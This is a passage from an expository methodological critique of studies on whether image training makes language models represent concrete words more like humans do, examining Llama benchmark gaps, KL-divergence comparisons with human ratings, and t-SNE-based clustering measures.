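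The 2% and 40% are invented, because Roy and colleagues do not report which benchmarks the questions in each bin come from. But PIQA questions are about handling physical objects, so many of them probably contain concrete words. If half of the 8B model's answers to them were invalid, those answers would widen the gap in the bins where PIQA questions were most common.

Question length could also affect the mix, because averages over more words vary less. If word scores were independent, averages over 26 words, the typical length in CommonsenseQA, would be about twice as spread out as averages over 120 words, the typical length in BoolQ with its passages. If Roy and colleagues included the passages when they calculated concreteness, BoolQ questions would cluster in the middle bins, and the outer bins would contain mostly shorter questions. BoolQ makes up more than a quarter of all the questions,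 and its gap in the small pair is below average.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by calculating the gap in each bin for each benchmark on its own. They could also fit a single model to all the answers:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}) = \alpha_{d,m} + \beta\, C(x) + \gamma\, m\, C(x)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the concreteness of question $x$, and $m$ is 1 for the vision-language model and 0 for the text-only model. The logit is the logarithm of a probability's odds. The term $\alpha_{d,m}$ gives each model its own level of performance on each benchmark, which accounts for PIQA's unusually large gap. If the vision-language model's advantage still increased with concreteness, $\gamma$ would be positive. A positive $\gamma$ would be much better evidence for the claim than the pooled bins, although questions in the same benchmark can still differ in difficulty, length and word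 frequency.

### Are the pairs matched?

According to Meta's announcement of the vision models, *Llama 3.2* (2024), its engineers updated the image encoder while training the adapter but intentionally left the language model's parameters unchanged. This was meant to keep the text abilities intact, so that developers could use the vision models as drop-in replacements for Llama 3.1. It raises a more basic problem for the comparison, which has so far assumed that the two models in a pair have different text abilities because one of them learned from images.

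In the documentation for *Llama-3.2-11B-Vision*, Meta similarly explains that it trained the adapter separately, on 6 billion pairs of images and text, and integrated it with the pre-trained Llama 3.1 language model. The adapter consists of extra layers, called cross-attention layers, that attend to the image. Meta placed one after every fourth layer of the text model.

These extra layers could still change the answers if they altered the hidden states when there was no image, which depends on the software that runs the model. Roy and colleagues used a library from Hugging Face, a company that publishes tools for running models. The file *modeling_llama3.py*, by the user AlexHung29629, adapts Hugging Face's code for this type of model. It skips a cross-attention layer, leaving the hidden states unchanged, if it has no image vectors from the current input or stored from an earlier step. According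 to a comment in the code, text-only input should skip these layers. The file is one user's adaptation, so it is only indirect evidence of what happened in the study.

If both descriptions apply to the base models that Roy and colleagues tested, the two models in a pair should give the same answers. Let $h_0$ be the starting vectors for a question, and let $F_1, \dots, F_L$ be the layers of the text model. Its final hidden states are

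$$h_L = F_L(F_{L-1}(\cdots F_1(h_0)))$$

The vision-language model has the same layers with the same parameters, plus cross-attention layers that it skips. If it receives the same tokens, it starts from the same $h_0$, reaches the same $h_L$, and assigns the same probability to every possible next token. So the gap should be zero in every bin, apart from occasional rounding differences.

The 11B vision model answered about 1,165 more questions correctly than the 8B text model, a gap far too large to come from rounding or luck. If both models had picked their answers at random according to the same probabilities, their overall scores would normally have differed by at most about one percentage point.

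The study's attention measurements also conflict with the idea that the models are identical on text. For each layer, Roy and colleagues calculated the correlation between concreteness and the spread of attention. In the small pair, the correlation is the same for both models to two decimal places in the first layer (−0.20), but differs in the second (−0.32 and −0.28). The large pair shows the same pattern. The cross-attention layers can't cause a difference this early, because the first of them comes later in the stack. So either the text layers had different parameters, or the models received or processed different input.

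The published results fit the idea that the extra layers did not run. With a cross-attention layer after every fourth text layer, the smaller vision model would have 40 layers and the larger one 100. Roy and colleagues report attention results for 32 and 80 layers, the numbers of text layers alone. But they could also have run the extra layers and left them out of the analysis.

### Possible explanations for the conflict

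This conflict is an inference from public documents, and comparing the models' parameters directly would test it. At least three explanations are possible, and the available evidence does not show which is right.

Roy and colleagues may have compared a base text model with an instruct vision model by mistake, though there is no direct evidence that they did. Both the paper and the poster describe the question-answering models as base versions, but a program could have loaded the instruct version of the vision model. That version would probably have followed the instruction to answer with a letter more reliably, which would produce a large gap on PIQA. In Meta's earlier experiments with adding images to Llama 3, engineers replaced the base text model's parameters with those of the instruction-tuned model before fine-tuning the adapter. An instruct vision model built this way would differ from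 a base text model even if the image training had changed nothing in the text layers.

The models may instead have been processed differently. In its *Mllama* documentation, Hugging Face recommends one program class for text alone and another for text with or without images. Roy and colleagues do not specify which they used. The two models might, for example, have received different starting tokens or had their answers scored differently. There is one sign of different input elsewhere in the study. When Roy and colleagues analysed how words cluster in the small pair, they used 8,000 words for each model, but the number of words at each level of concreteness differed between the two. People rated the words' concreteness independently of the models, so the two sets of words cannot have been the same. This does not prove that the questions or prompts also differed.

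The third possibility is that Meta changed the text parameters at a stage its announcement doesn't cover. The company describes training first on a large, noisy collection of image-text pairs, then on a smaller, higher-quality one, followed by further training for the instruct versions. It says it left the language model unchanged during "adapter training", but doesn't say which rounds that includes. In the earlier Llama 3 experiments, the engineers kept the text parameters frozen in both the first rounds and fine-tuning, which makes a later change less likely but does not rule it out for the released models.

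Meta gives text scores for the vision models, such as 73.0% for the 11B model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These might have helped, but they are for the instruct versions. For the base versions, Meta reports only scores on tasks with images.

Anyone who downloads both models could subtract the parameters of each text layer in one from those of the corresponding layer in the other, then give both models identical tokens and compare the probabilities they assign to the answers. If the parameters and probabilities matched, the gap must have come from the choice of checkpoint or the processing. If the parameters differed, Meta's description would not apply to the released text layers. Each model's individual answers would also help, but Roy and colleagues published only overall accuracies.

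Whether the two models in a pair have identical text layers matters for the rest of the study, because the results on clustering, attention and human-like ratings use the same families of models. If a base pair has identical text layers, image training can't have caused any difference between the two models on text-only input. The same question applies separately to the instruct pair, because its models have gone through further training.

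A change in the text parameters would not show that the images helped, either, because the model might have improved through the text that came with them. In Meta's earlier experiments, that text included questions with answers as well as captions. To isolate the effect of the images, researchers would need to train another copy of the text model on the same captions and questions without the images. They could also train a copy with the images paired with the wrong captions. If the copy trained with correctly paired images answered concrete questions better than both others, the images would be the most likely reason.

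### What other comparisons have found

Earlier studies often found that training language models on images made them worse at text-only tasks. Roy and colleagues cite examples published between 2021 and 2023 by Iki and Aizawa, by Singh and colleagues, and by Madasu and Lal. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax because it occurs as the model learns to connect text with images. Freezing the language model, as Meta describes, is one way to avoid it.

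Whether image training helps may depend on the task. In a 2023 study, Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor examined encoder models, which produce vectors for a whole text instead of continuing it. Models trained on both images and language did better at visual language understanding, without extra training for the tasks. Knowing which colour a fruit usually has would be an example of this ability. This is more direct evidence about visual knowledge than a higher score on school science, because the tasks test information that images are likely to provide.

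In 2025, Qin and colleagues made a closer comparison of matched language and vision-language models, focusing on taxonomic knowledge, or which categories things belong to, such as that a Labrador is a dog. As Roy and colleagues report, image training could improve performance on text alone by helping models use this knowledge. But Qin and colleagues also concluded, in the words of their paper's title, that the training "does not fundamentally alter" the knowledge itself.

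A model can have knowledge that it fails to use. It may answer correctly when asked whether a Labrador is a dog, but fail to apply that fact when a passage mentions a Labrador and the question is about dogs. If image training corrects this failure, benchmark accuracy rises even though the model's knowledge of Labradors has not changed. This could explain the gaps in the Llama study, but overall accuracy is not enough to tell better use of existing knowledge from richer word meanings.

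Roy and colleagues see their findings as extending this work and claim that image training provides "a highly targeted benefit" to concrete concepts. Their results look less targeted, because the vision-language models were ahead on all seven benchmarks, including BoolQ, which uses encyclopedia passages, and SIQA, which covers social situations. A general improvement in answering questions, combined with invalid answers on PIQA, would explain these scores at least as well.

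Mickus and colleagues controlled the training more tightly, because they built the models for the comparison and compared only those with equal accuracy. This removed one of the main problems with the Llama pairs, where the vision-language model was better at the tasks overall. But they found only a very small difference, and their experiment did not isolate the effect of video. Models of that size also may not show effects that appear only with much more training.

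Other pairs of models could help resolve the disagreement. Roy and colleagues suggest repeating the whole study with Molmo, a vision-language model whose developers released its parameters and training data, and OLMo, a related text-only model. With that data, researchers could also count how often each word appeared and check whether the benchmark questions resembled the captions. Roy and colleagues have tried their attention analysis on another model family, Qwen2, but have not repeated the question-answering test on it.

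The best-supported benefit of image training is the ability to use images. Meta reports that its base 11B and 90B models scored 66.8% and 73.6% on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about pictures. On text alone, the evidence favours narrower benefits, which are better performance on tasks that require visual knowledge and better use of what a model already knows about categories. The evidence for a larger gain on more concrete questions comes from the Llama comparison, and it will remain weak until someone calculates the trend within each benchmark and checks whether the two models' text layers differ.

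## Comparisons with human judgements

Accuracy on benchmark questions depends on many things besides word meanings, such as whether a model answers in the requested form. A more direct test is to ask models the same questions about words that psychologists ask people, and measure how closely the answers agree. Roy and colleagues had the instruct versions of their large matched pair rate the concreteness of the words in the benchmark questions. They predicted that the vision-language model's ratings would be closer to the human ratings, especially for concrete words.

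### Concreteness ratings from the Llama models

A word such as "apple" may occur in many questions, and the model rates it each time. The model's distribution for a word, $p_m(r \mid w)$, is the share of occurrences of word $w$ to which model $m$ gave rating $r$. The human distribution, $p_H(r \mid w)$, is the share of people who gave the word that rating. To compare the two, Roy and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

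$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_r p(r)\,\ln\frac{p(r)}{q(r)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical, and it grows when ratings that are common under $p$ are rare under $q$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result, so the comparison uses the average of the two directions.

Suppose 80% of people gave "apple" a 5 and 20% gave it a 4, while the model gave each rating half the time. The divergence of the model from the people is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22$. In the other direction it is 0.19, so the average is 0.21.

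If the model always gives "apple" a 5, the sum includes $0.2\ln(0.2/0)$, which is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by replacing zeros with a tiny number, but the number they choose affects the result. The average divergence for "apple" would be 1.2 if they used one in a million and 2.2 if they used one in ten billion. For a word that the model always rated 4 and people always rated 5, the average would be 13.8 or 23.0.

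The mean divergence was 10.1 for the text-only model and 9.4 for the vision-language model. Values this high must come largely from ratings with a share of zero, which were replaced with small numbers. With about 25 human ratings per word, the smallest share above zero is about 0.04, so without zeros the divergence of the model from the people can't exceed $\ln 25$, or 3.2. The divergence in the other direction would have to reach 15.6 for the two to average 9.4. The model would then have to give at least one of the ratings to fewer than one in five million occurrences of a word, but there were only 12,260 questions. Roy and colleagues do not say how they handled zeros, so we can't tell whether a difference of 0.7 is large.

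The human ratings vary because people disagree about a word they see on its own, whereas the model's ratings vary because the word occurs in different questions. A model that rates a word consistently will miss some of the ratings people gave, so it will have a high divergence from the human distribution even if its average rating is right. Comparing average ratings would avoid this problem.

The paper also describes the rating scale inconsistently. According to the main text, the models used the same scale as the human raters, who gave whole numbers from 1 to 5. But the printed prompt specifies ratings from 1.0 to 7.0, with decimals, and gives 6.2 for "apple" and 2.77 for "freedom" as examples. If the models received this prompt, their ratings needed converting before the comparison, and the paper describes no conversion.

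| Treatment of 6.2 | Value | Nearest whole number |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 6.2 | 6 |
| Rescale it from 1–7 to 1–5 | 4.47 | 4 |
| Cap it at 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the model's ratings were left unchanged, many of those for concrete words would exceed 5, the highest rating a person could give, so agreement should get worse as concreteness increases. Capping the ratings at 5 would turn everything between 5 and 7 into a 5, which is what most people give very concrete words, so agreement would improve with concreteness even if the model's ratings of those words were imprecise. Rescaling and rounding would turn 6.2 into 4 but 6.3 into 5, so a trivial difference between two models' ratings could produce a large difference in divergence.

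Roy and colleagues put the most emphasis on how divergence changes with concreteness. They grouped words by human concreteness ratings into bins half a point wide and fitted a line through the average divergence in each bin. For the vision-language model, divergence fell by 1.810 per point of concreteness ($R^2 = 0.857$, $p < 0.001$). For the text-only model, it fell by 1.048, which was not statistically significant ($R^2 = 0.328$, $p > 0.1$). They conclude that training with images improves judgements most for words that name perceptible things.

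But one significant slope and one non-significant slope may not differ significantly from each other. If there were eight bins, the published figures imply standard errors of about 0.30 and 0.61. The difference between the slopes is 0.76, only about 1.1 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. This calculation is rough because it treats the slopes as independent, although both lines use the same words. Some decline is also likely for any model, because people agree most about concrete words, and a model that consistently rates those words highly will easily match people's ratings.

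### Comparing whole arrangements of words

Ratings place words on one scale at a time, whereas representational similarity analysis compares how two systems arrange a whole set of words. It can compare people's choices with a list of vectors because it uses only the distances between words within each system.

The first step is to use people's judgements to obtain a distance for every pair of words. The second is to calculate the model's distance for each pair, often as one minus the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors. The third is to correlate the two sets of distances, usually by rank. Here is an invented example with four words.

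| Pair | Distance for people | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| banana, lemon | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| banana, hammer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| lemon, hammer | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| hammer, justice | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| banana, justice | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| lemon, justice | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The rank correlation is 0.89. Much of it comes from "justice", which is far from the three objects in both columns. If the model's distances between the objects were in the reverse order of people's, the correlation would still be 0.71. A model can therefore score well by separating abstract words from concrete ones, even if its distances between the concrete words don't match people's.

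Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, examined how much of the agreement between people and models comes from concreteness. They chose 40 German nouns and showed them to 40 native speakers in groups of three, such as the words for "body", "face" and "figure". The participants picked the word least like the other two. Each person judged 247 triplets, so together they judged each of the 9,880 possible triplets once. Each pair of words appeared in 38 triplets, and the pair's similarity was the share of those triplets in which the participant picked the third word.

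None of the five models was trained on images. The correlation with people's distances was 0.53 for word2vec and 0.51 for fastText, two older systems that give each word a single fixed vector. It was 0.37 and 0.24 for two versions of BERT and 0.14 for GPT-2. For BERT and GPT-2, Iaia and colleagues used the vectors that enter the first layer, before attention has added any context, so the low correlations may not apply to the models' later hidden states.

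They then removed concreteness from the vectors. They fitted a regression on several hundred words to predict each word's vector from its concreteness score, subtracted the predicted part from the vectors of the 40 test words, and recalculated the distances. Agreement with people fell by 20.6% on average, and by 26% for word2vec, which would take its correlation from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity of spelling reduced agreement by less than 7.6%.

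Concreteness therefore mattered more than these other properties, but about four fifths of the agreement remained without it. Iaia and colleagues call the agreement "substantially driven by concreteness", which overstates a contribution of about a fifth. The choice of words may also have inflated the role of concreteness. They took all 40 words from a single cluster of related nouns, the one with the widest range of concreteness, so the words differed less than usual in other aspects of meaning. However, some effect of concreteness may have remained, because the regression could remove only a linear effect and used computer-generated concreteness scores, which correlated at 0.86 with the participants' own ratings.

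### Ratings for the senses and for movement

Models that agree with people about how concrete words are may not agree with them about particular kinds of experience. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of words on 18 dimensions with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Seven of the dimensions were general properties such as concreteness, pleasantness and size, rated for 5,553 words. The other 11, six for perception and five for action, came from *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* and were rated for 4,442 words.

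The models did best on the general properties. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for pleasantness and 0.71 for concreteness, and GPT-4's at 0.93 for both. Xu and colleagues also used agreement between people as a standard, testing whether a model's ratings matched one person's less closely than another person's did. For the general properties, they found no evidence that the model matched less closely in 16 of the 28 combinations of model and dimension. The same was true of 4 of 24 combinations for perception and 2 of 20 for action, all six with GPT-4.

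Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, but calculated the models' distances from the models' ratings instead of their internal vectors. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for perception than for the general properties, but about 0.21 lower for action. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. They suggest that people describe movements less often than sights or sounds, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

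Those models date from 2023, and newer ones do much better on the senses. Chlapanis and colleagues had models rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions from 1 to 7. For the five sensory dimensions, the average correlation with people's ratings was 0.89 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.1, which learned only from text, rose from −0.16 with 8 billion parameters to 0.73 with 70 billion. Some of the strongest models still did poorly on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.12 on the self-motion dimension, and Llama 3.1 fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.50, as it got larger.

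The paper's main text gives the human ceiling for all 14 dimensions as 0.89, but the calculation in its appendix gives 0.78. If 0.78 is correct, the best model, at 0.76, agreed with people almost as well as one group of people would agree with another.

### Listing what comes to mind

A rating task specifies which property to consider. In a property-generation task, people or models are given a word and list its properties freely, so the answers also depend on which properties come up first. Chlapanis and colleagues repeated two such experiments with the models from their rating task.

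In the first, each model listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, ten times. The prompt gave "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun" as example answers for "sympathy". Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sorted the properties into four categories: senses and movement, internal states and emotions, social situations, and verbal associations. For each category, the researchers calculated the share of each word's properties that fell into it and correlated the model's shares with people's. They then averaged the four correlations. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average, 0.37, which was far below the human ceiling.

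Models listed more verbal associations than people did, but fewer emotions and internal states. When a model mentioned the senses about as often as people did, it tended to mention them for different words. The models' answers resembled each other more than they resembled people's, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Gemini's sorting of the answers does not explain the gap. Its labels matched a human annotator's only 67% of the time, compared with 77% agreement between two people in the original study, but relabelling the answers of three leading models by hand changed the average correlation by only about 0.01. Translation could be a bigger problem, because the original experiment used German words and the models received English ones, but the second experiment started from English data and produced a similar result. The best model reached 0.36 on 236 abstract words, where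 the human ceiling was 0.91. The models did better on concrete words, reaching between 0.29 and 0.53, but were still far from human agreement.

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover information about the senses and emotions when a question names them, but do not use it as people do when answering freely. Using sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into more interpretable features, they found further evidence in two Gemma models that this information was present and could affect the answers. For most of the 14 dimensions, the best feature's activity correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Setting a feature for social content to a high value raised the share of social properties in the model's lists by 14.7 percentage points.

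The models' lists may instead reflect a style of answering. Developers train chat models to give clear, informative responses, and "fairness" is a more informative response to "justice" than a memory of being punished at school. A low correlation on this task might then reflect how the models learned to write lists much more than what they associate with a word.

### Do models trained with images agree more?

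Xu and colleagues treated GPT-4 and Gemini as models with visual training and compared them with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text. They expected the most improvement on dimensions associated with sight in the human ratings, such as how easily a word brings an image to mind. A dimension's association with sight explained about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and about 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

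Images could explain that pattern, but the models were not matched pairs, and the companies did not disclose enough about the models' size, data and training to rule out other causes. The rise in Llama 3.1's sensory score shows that a larger text-only model can do much better on perception. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

Chlapanis and colleagues tested 21 models, including text-only and vision-language versions of Qwen3 at the same sizes, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives correlations with people.

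| Task | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, all 14 dimensions | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Ratings, senses only | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Listed properties, abstract words (first experiment) | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Listed properties, concrete words (second experiment) | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The vision-language models, marked VL, agreed less with people in the rating task, with the largest drop on the senses, where images should have helped most. There was little difference for properties of concrete words. The models in each pair may also have differed in other training, so this is not evidence that images do harm. But it is the opposite of what Roy and colleagues found for Llama, and it casts doubt on whether image training generally makes ratings more human-like.

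*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) compared models, including Qwen2.5 and its vision-language counterpart, with human ratings of concreteness for 2,082 words and of imagery for 2,108. It also paired the words with photographs from public collections. According to its title, the photographs made the models' judgements worse, which suggests that access to visual information is not enough to produce human-like ratings.

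### From agreement to grounding

Even a perfect match between a model's ratings and people's wouldn't show that the model had perceptual grounding, because people write down so much of what they perceive. Recipe writers mention that lemons are sour, and product reviewers complain about rough towels. A model can learn from such sentences to rate "lemon" high for taste and "towel" high for touch. Köper and Schulte im Walde's network, for example, predicted concreteness ratings from text alone. Some models may even have learned the human ratings themselves, since several of the lists are public.

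The prompts also encourage models to report what people think. When Xu and colleagues asked how strongly "you" experience something through the senses or the body, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience it instead. Roy and colleagues told their models to act as an expert in the psychology of language. Answering either prompt well requires knowledge of human judgements, which a model can get from text.

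To distinguish imitation from grounding, researchers need to test information that the text did not contain. They could invent names for unfamiliar objects and write sentences that use the names without describing how the objects look. They could then train copies of a model on these sentences with the right photographs, the wrong photographs or none, the same comparison that would isolate the effect of images on benchmark accuracy. If only the copy with the right photographs did better than guessing on written questions such as "Is a dax striped?", it must have connected the name with what was in the photographs. If all three did better than guessing, and equally well, the sentences must have revealed the answers. A high correlation with existing ratings cannot distinguish imitation from grounding, because either could produce it.

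One reply is that the source of the knowledge doesn't matter. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people born with limited vision understood colour words much as sighted people do. We wouldn't say that a blind person who knows that bananas are yellow is merely imitating sighted people. If a text-only model gives the same answers and draws the same conclusions from them, it seems arbitrary to discount its knowledge because it came from text.

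This reply works well if the question is what a model knows, but it helps less with the claim that image training made the Llama ratings more human-like, because that claim is about the source of the knowledge. Knowing the source also helps predict where a model will fail. A model that learned about the senses from text should do worst on experiences that people seldom describe, and the weak results for movement fit that prediction. The comparison with blind people is also limited, because they can touch, peel and eat a banana, and so can connect the word with other senses.

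## Geometry: do words cluster by concreteness?

A model's ratings of words depend partly on how it handles the request for ratings, so Roy and colleagues also examined its hidden states. They report that, as they predicted, words of similar concreteness lay closer together in the models trained with images. On their conference poster, they write that visual grounding encourages words for perceptible things to occupy "a more coherent subregion of the space".

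### Measuring how tightly words cluster

The cosine distance between two vectors depends on the angle $\theta$ between them and not on their lengths:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = 1 - \cos\theta$$

Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Within-group dispersion is the average distance over all pairs of words in a group. A low value means the group is tight, but it doesn't necessarily mean that words outside the group are any farther away.

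The silhouette score includes that comparison. For word $i$, let $a(i)$ be the average distance to the other words in its group, and $b(i)$ the average distance to the words in the nearest other group. The score is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means the word is much closer to its own group than to any other, a score near 0 means the groups are barely separate, and a negative score means the word is closer to another group.

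Suppose "banana", "lemon", "justice" and "freedom" have two-dimensional vectors at angles of 0°, 20°, 60° and 80°. The concrete pair and the abstract pair each have a dispersion of 0.06. The average distance from "banana" to the abstract words is 0.66, so its silhouette is $(0.66 - 0.06)/0.66 = 0.91$. If we halve all the angles, the dispersion of each pair falls to 0.015. But the silhouette of "banana" only rises to 0.92, because the two pairs have also moved closer to each other. If a study reported only dispersion, the groups would look much better defined even though the whole arrangement had just shrunk.

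### The result on a two-dimensional map

Roy and colleagues sorted words into five bins by rounding their human ratings to whole numbers, so a word rated 4.6 went into bin 5. They took each word's last-layer hidden state wherever it occurred and averaged these into a single vector. They then used t-SNE, an algorithm that turns long vectors into points on a flat map, and measured cosine distances between the points. The dispersion of bin $\ell$ is

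$$D_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{w \neq w' \in W_\ell} \left[1 - \cos\big(z(w), z(w')\big)\right]$$

where $W_\ell$ is the set of words in the bin and $z(w)$ is the position of word $w$ on the map.

| Concreteness | 8B text | 11B vision | Fall | 70B text | 90B vision | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most abstract) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
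| 3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 5 (most concrete) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

The vision-language model has the lower dispersion in every row. For the most concrete words, dispersion fell from 0.76 to 0.66 in the small pair and from 0.87 to 0.77 in the large one. It fell slightly more for the most abstract words, though rounding could account for the difference. Either way, the figures don't support Roy and colleagues' claim that the effect is largest for the most concrete words.

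The table does fit a weaker version of their claim, that concreteness increases from one side of the map to the other. The most abstract and most concrete words would then gather on opposite sides, and the words in between would spread around the middle. Dispersion would be lowest at the two ends of the concreteness scale, as it is here, and a clearer gradient would lower it mainly there.

Any such gradient is loose. In a large group, dispersion is approximately $1 - R^2$, where $R$ is the length of the average of the words' directions, taken as unit vectors. As dispersion falls from 0.76 to 0.66, $R$ rises from 0.49 to 0.58. If the most concrete words were spread evenly along an arc around the origin of the map, the arc would narrow from about 220° to 195°, which is still more than half the circle.

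Roy and colleagues also infer that if concrete words occupy a tighter region, their representations must be more consistent across contexts. This doesn't follow, because they averaged each word's vectors across contexts before comparing words. "Banana" and "lemon" could have similar averages even if the vector for "banana" varied widely between sentences.

### What t-SNE preserves

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), van der Maaten and Hinton set out to draw maps that keep near neighbours together. The algorithm begins by turning distances between the original vectors into probabilities. The probability that word $i$ would pick word $j$ as its neighbour is

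$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-r_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-r_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the straight-line distance between the original vectors of the two words, and $\sigma_i$ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each word and is usually between 5 and 50. The algorithm adjusts $\sigma_i$ for each word to match it, then combines the probabilities in the two directions into a single value, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, for $n$ words.

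The algorithm also calculates a similarity for each pair of points on the map from the distance $\rho_{ij}$ between them:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{1/(1 + \rho_{ij}^2)}{\sum_{k \neq l} 1/(1 + \rho_{kl}^2)}$$

t-SNE scatters the points randomly near the origin and moves them step by step to reduce the KL divergence between the $p$ and $q$ values. The divergence rises a lot when two neighbours end up far apart on the map, but only a little when two distant words end up close together. The map is therefore a better guide to which words are neighbours than to how far apart distant words are.

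In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues compared six mapping methods on four datasets, including paragraphs from Wikipedia. The t-SNE maps preserved nearest neighbours best, while two older methods better preserved the overall pattern of distances. They recommend using such maps to explore data and suggest hypotheses, but not for further calculations, which would pick up the maps' distortions. Roy and colleagues' dispersion figures are calculated from such maps.

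Cosine distance adds a further problem, because it measures angles from the map's origin. t-SNE uses only the distances between points, so shifting the whole map leaves the fit unchanged. Two words at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ have a cosine distance of 2, the largest possible. If we shift the map 10 units to the right, the words are at $(11, 0)$ and $(9, 0)$, and their cosine distance is 0. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that rotating or shifting a t-SNE map makes no difference, and that the map generally distorts large-scale distances.

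In practice, the origin usually stays near the middle of the map. Jeong and Wu (2024), in *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud*, analysed an idealised version of the algorithm in which the points move continuously instead of in steps. In this version, the average position of the points never changes, so a map that starts centred on the origin stays centred there. The cosine distance between two words then depends on whether they are on the same side of the middle. A compact cluster near the edge would have a dispersion close to 0, but the same cluster placed around the origin would have a dispersion of about 1.

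A cluster's position on the map can depend on the random starting positions, and its place relative to other clusters may mean little. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters even on maps that do not preserve those distances. Roy and colleagues do not report repeating the analysis from other starting positions, so we can't tell how much a value such as 0.66 would vary between runs.

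### Clusters that a map exaggerates

A map can also give a false impression of how separate the groups are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that data with strong clusters and data with almost none can produce exactly the same t-SNE maps. The reason is that adding the same amount $C$ to every squared distance between two different points does not change the probabilities:

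$$\frac{e^{-(r_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(r_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in every term, above and below the line, and cancels.

For example, suppose that words in the same group are a distance of 1 apart and words in different groups are 3 apart. The silhouette is $(3-1)/3 = 0.67$. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes them from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette falls to 0.04, but t-SNE produces the same maps from both sets of distances. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset there is another with the same maps and a silhouette as close to zero as we like.

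They also prove the reverse, that nearly identical data can produce very different maps. This is most likely when all the points are about equally far apart, which is common for vectors with many dimensions. In one demonstration, they took 200 points at equal distances from each other and changed the squared distances by about 1% or less, which produced maps with very different shapes. They found a related weakness in real text, using vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 artificial points chosen to disrupt the map could halve the articles' silhouette on it.

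Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE can recover clusters that are well separated in the original data. But Roy and colleagues need to infer groups among the original vectors from groups on the map, and the proof does not cover that inference.

### The results on the unreduced vectors

The final version of the paper also reports results for the small pair's original vectors, without t-SNE. Roy and colleagues conclude that the analysis "holds true for the raw embedding data as well". They give no such results for the large pair.

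| Concreteness | Dispersion, 8B text | Dispersion, 11B vision | Fall | Silhouette, 8B text | Silhouette, 11B vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.670 | 0.552 | 0.118 | −0.011 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.681 | 0.571 | 0.110 | −0.037 | −0.032 |
| 3 | 0.653 | 0.551 | 0.102 | −0.029 | −0.020 |
| 4 | 0.642 | 0.548 | 0.094 | −0.044 | −0.037 |
| 5 | 0.569 | 0.497 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.065 |

Dispersion is again lower for the vision-language model in every row. But the drop is largest for the most abstract words and shrinks steadily as concreteness increases, the opposite of what Roy and colleagues predicted. The percentage drop also shrinks, from 18% to 13%.

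The silhouettes are all close to zero, so neither model arranges its words in separate groups by concreteness. The vision-language model scores slightly higher in the first four rows, but the text-only model scores higher for the most concrete words, where images should help most. Averaged over all 8,000 words, the silhouette is −0.016 for the text-only model and −0.012 for the vision-language model.

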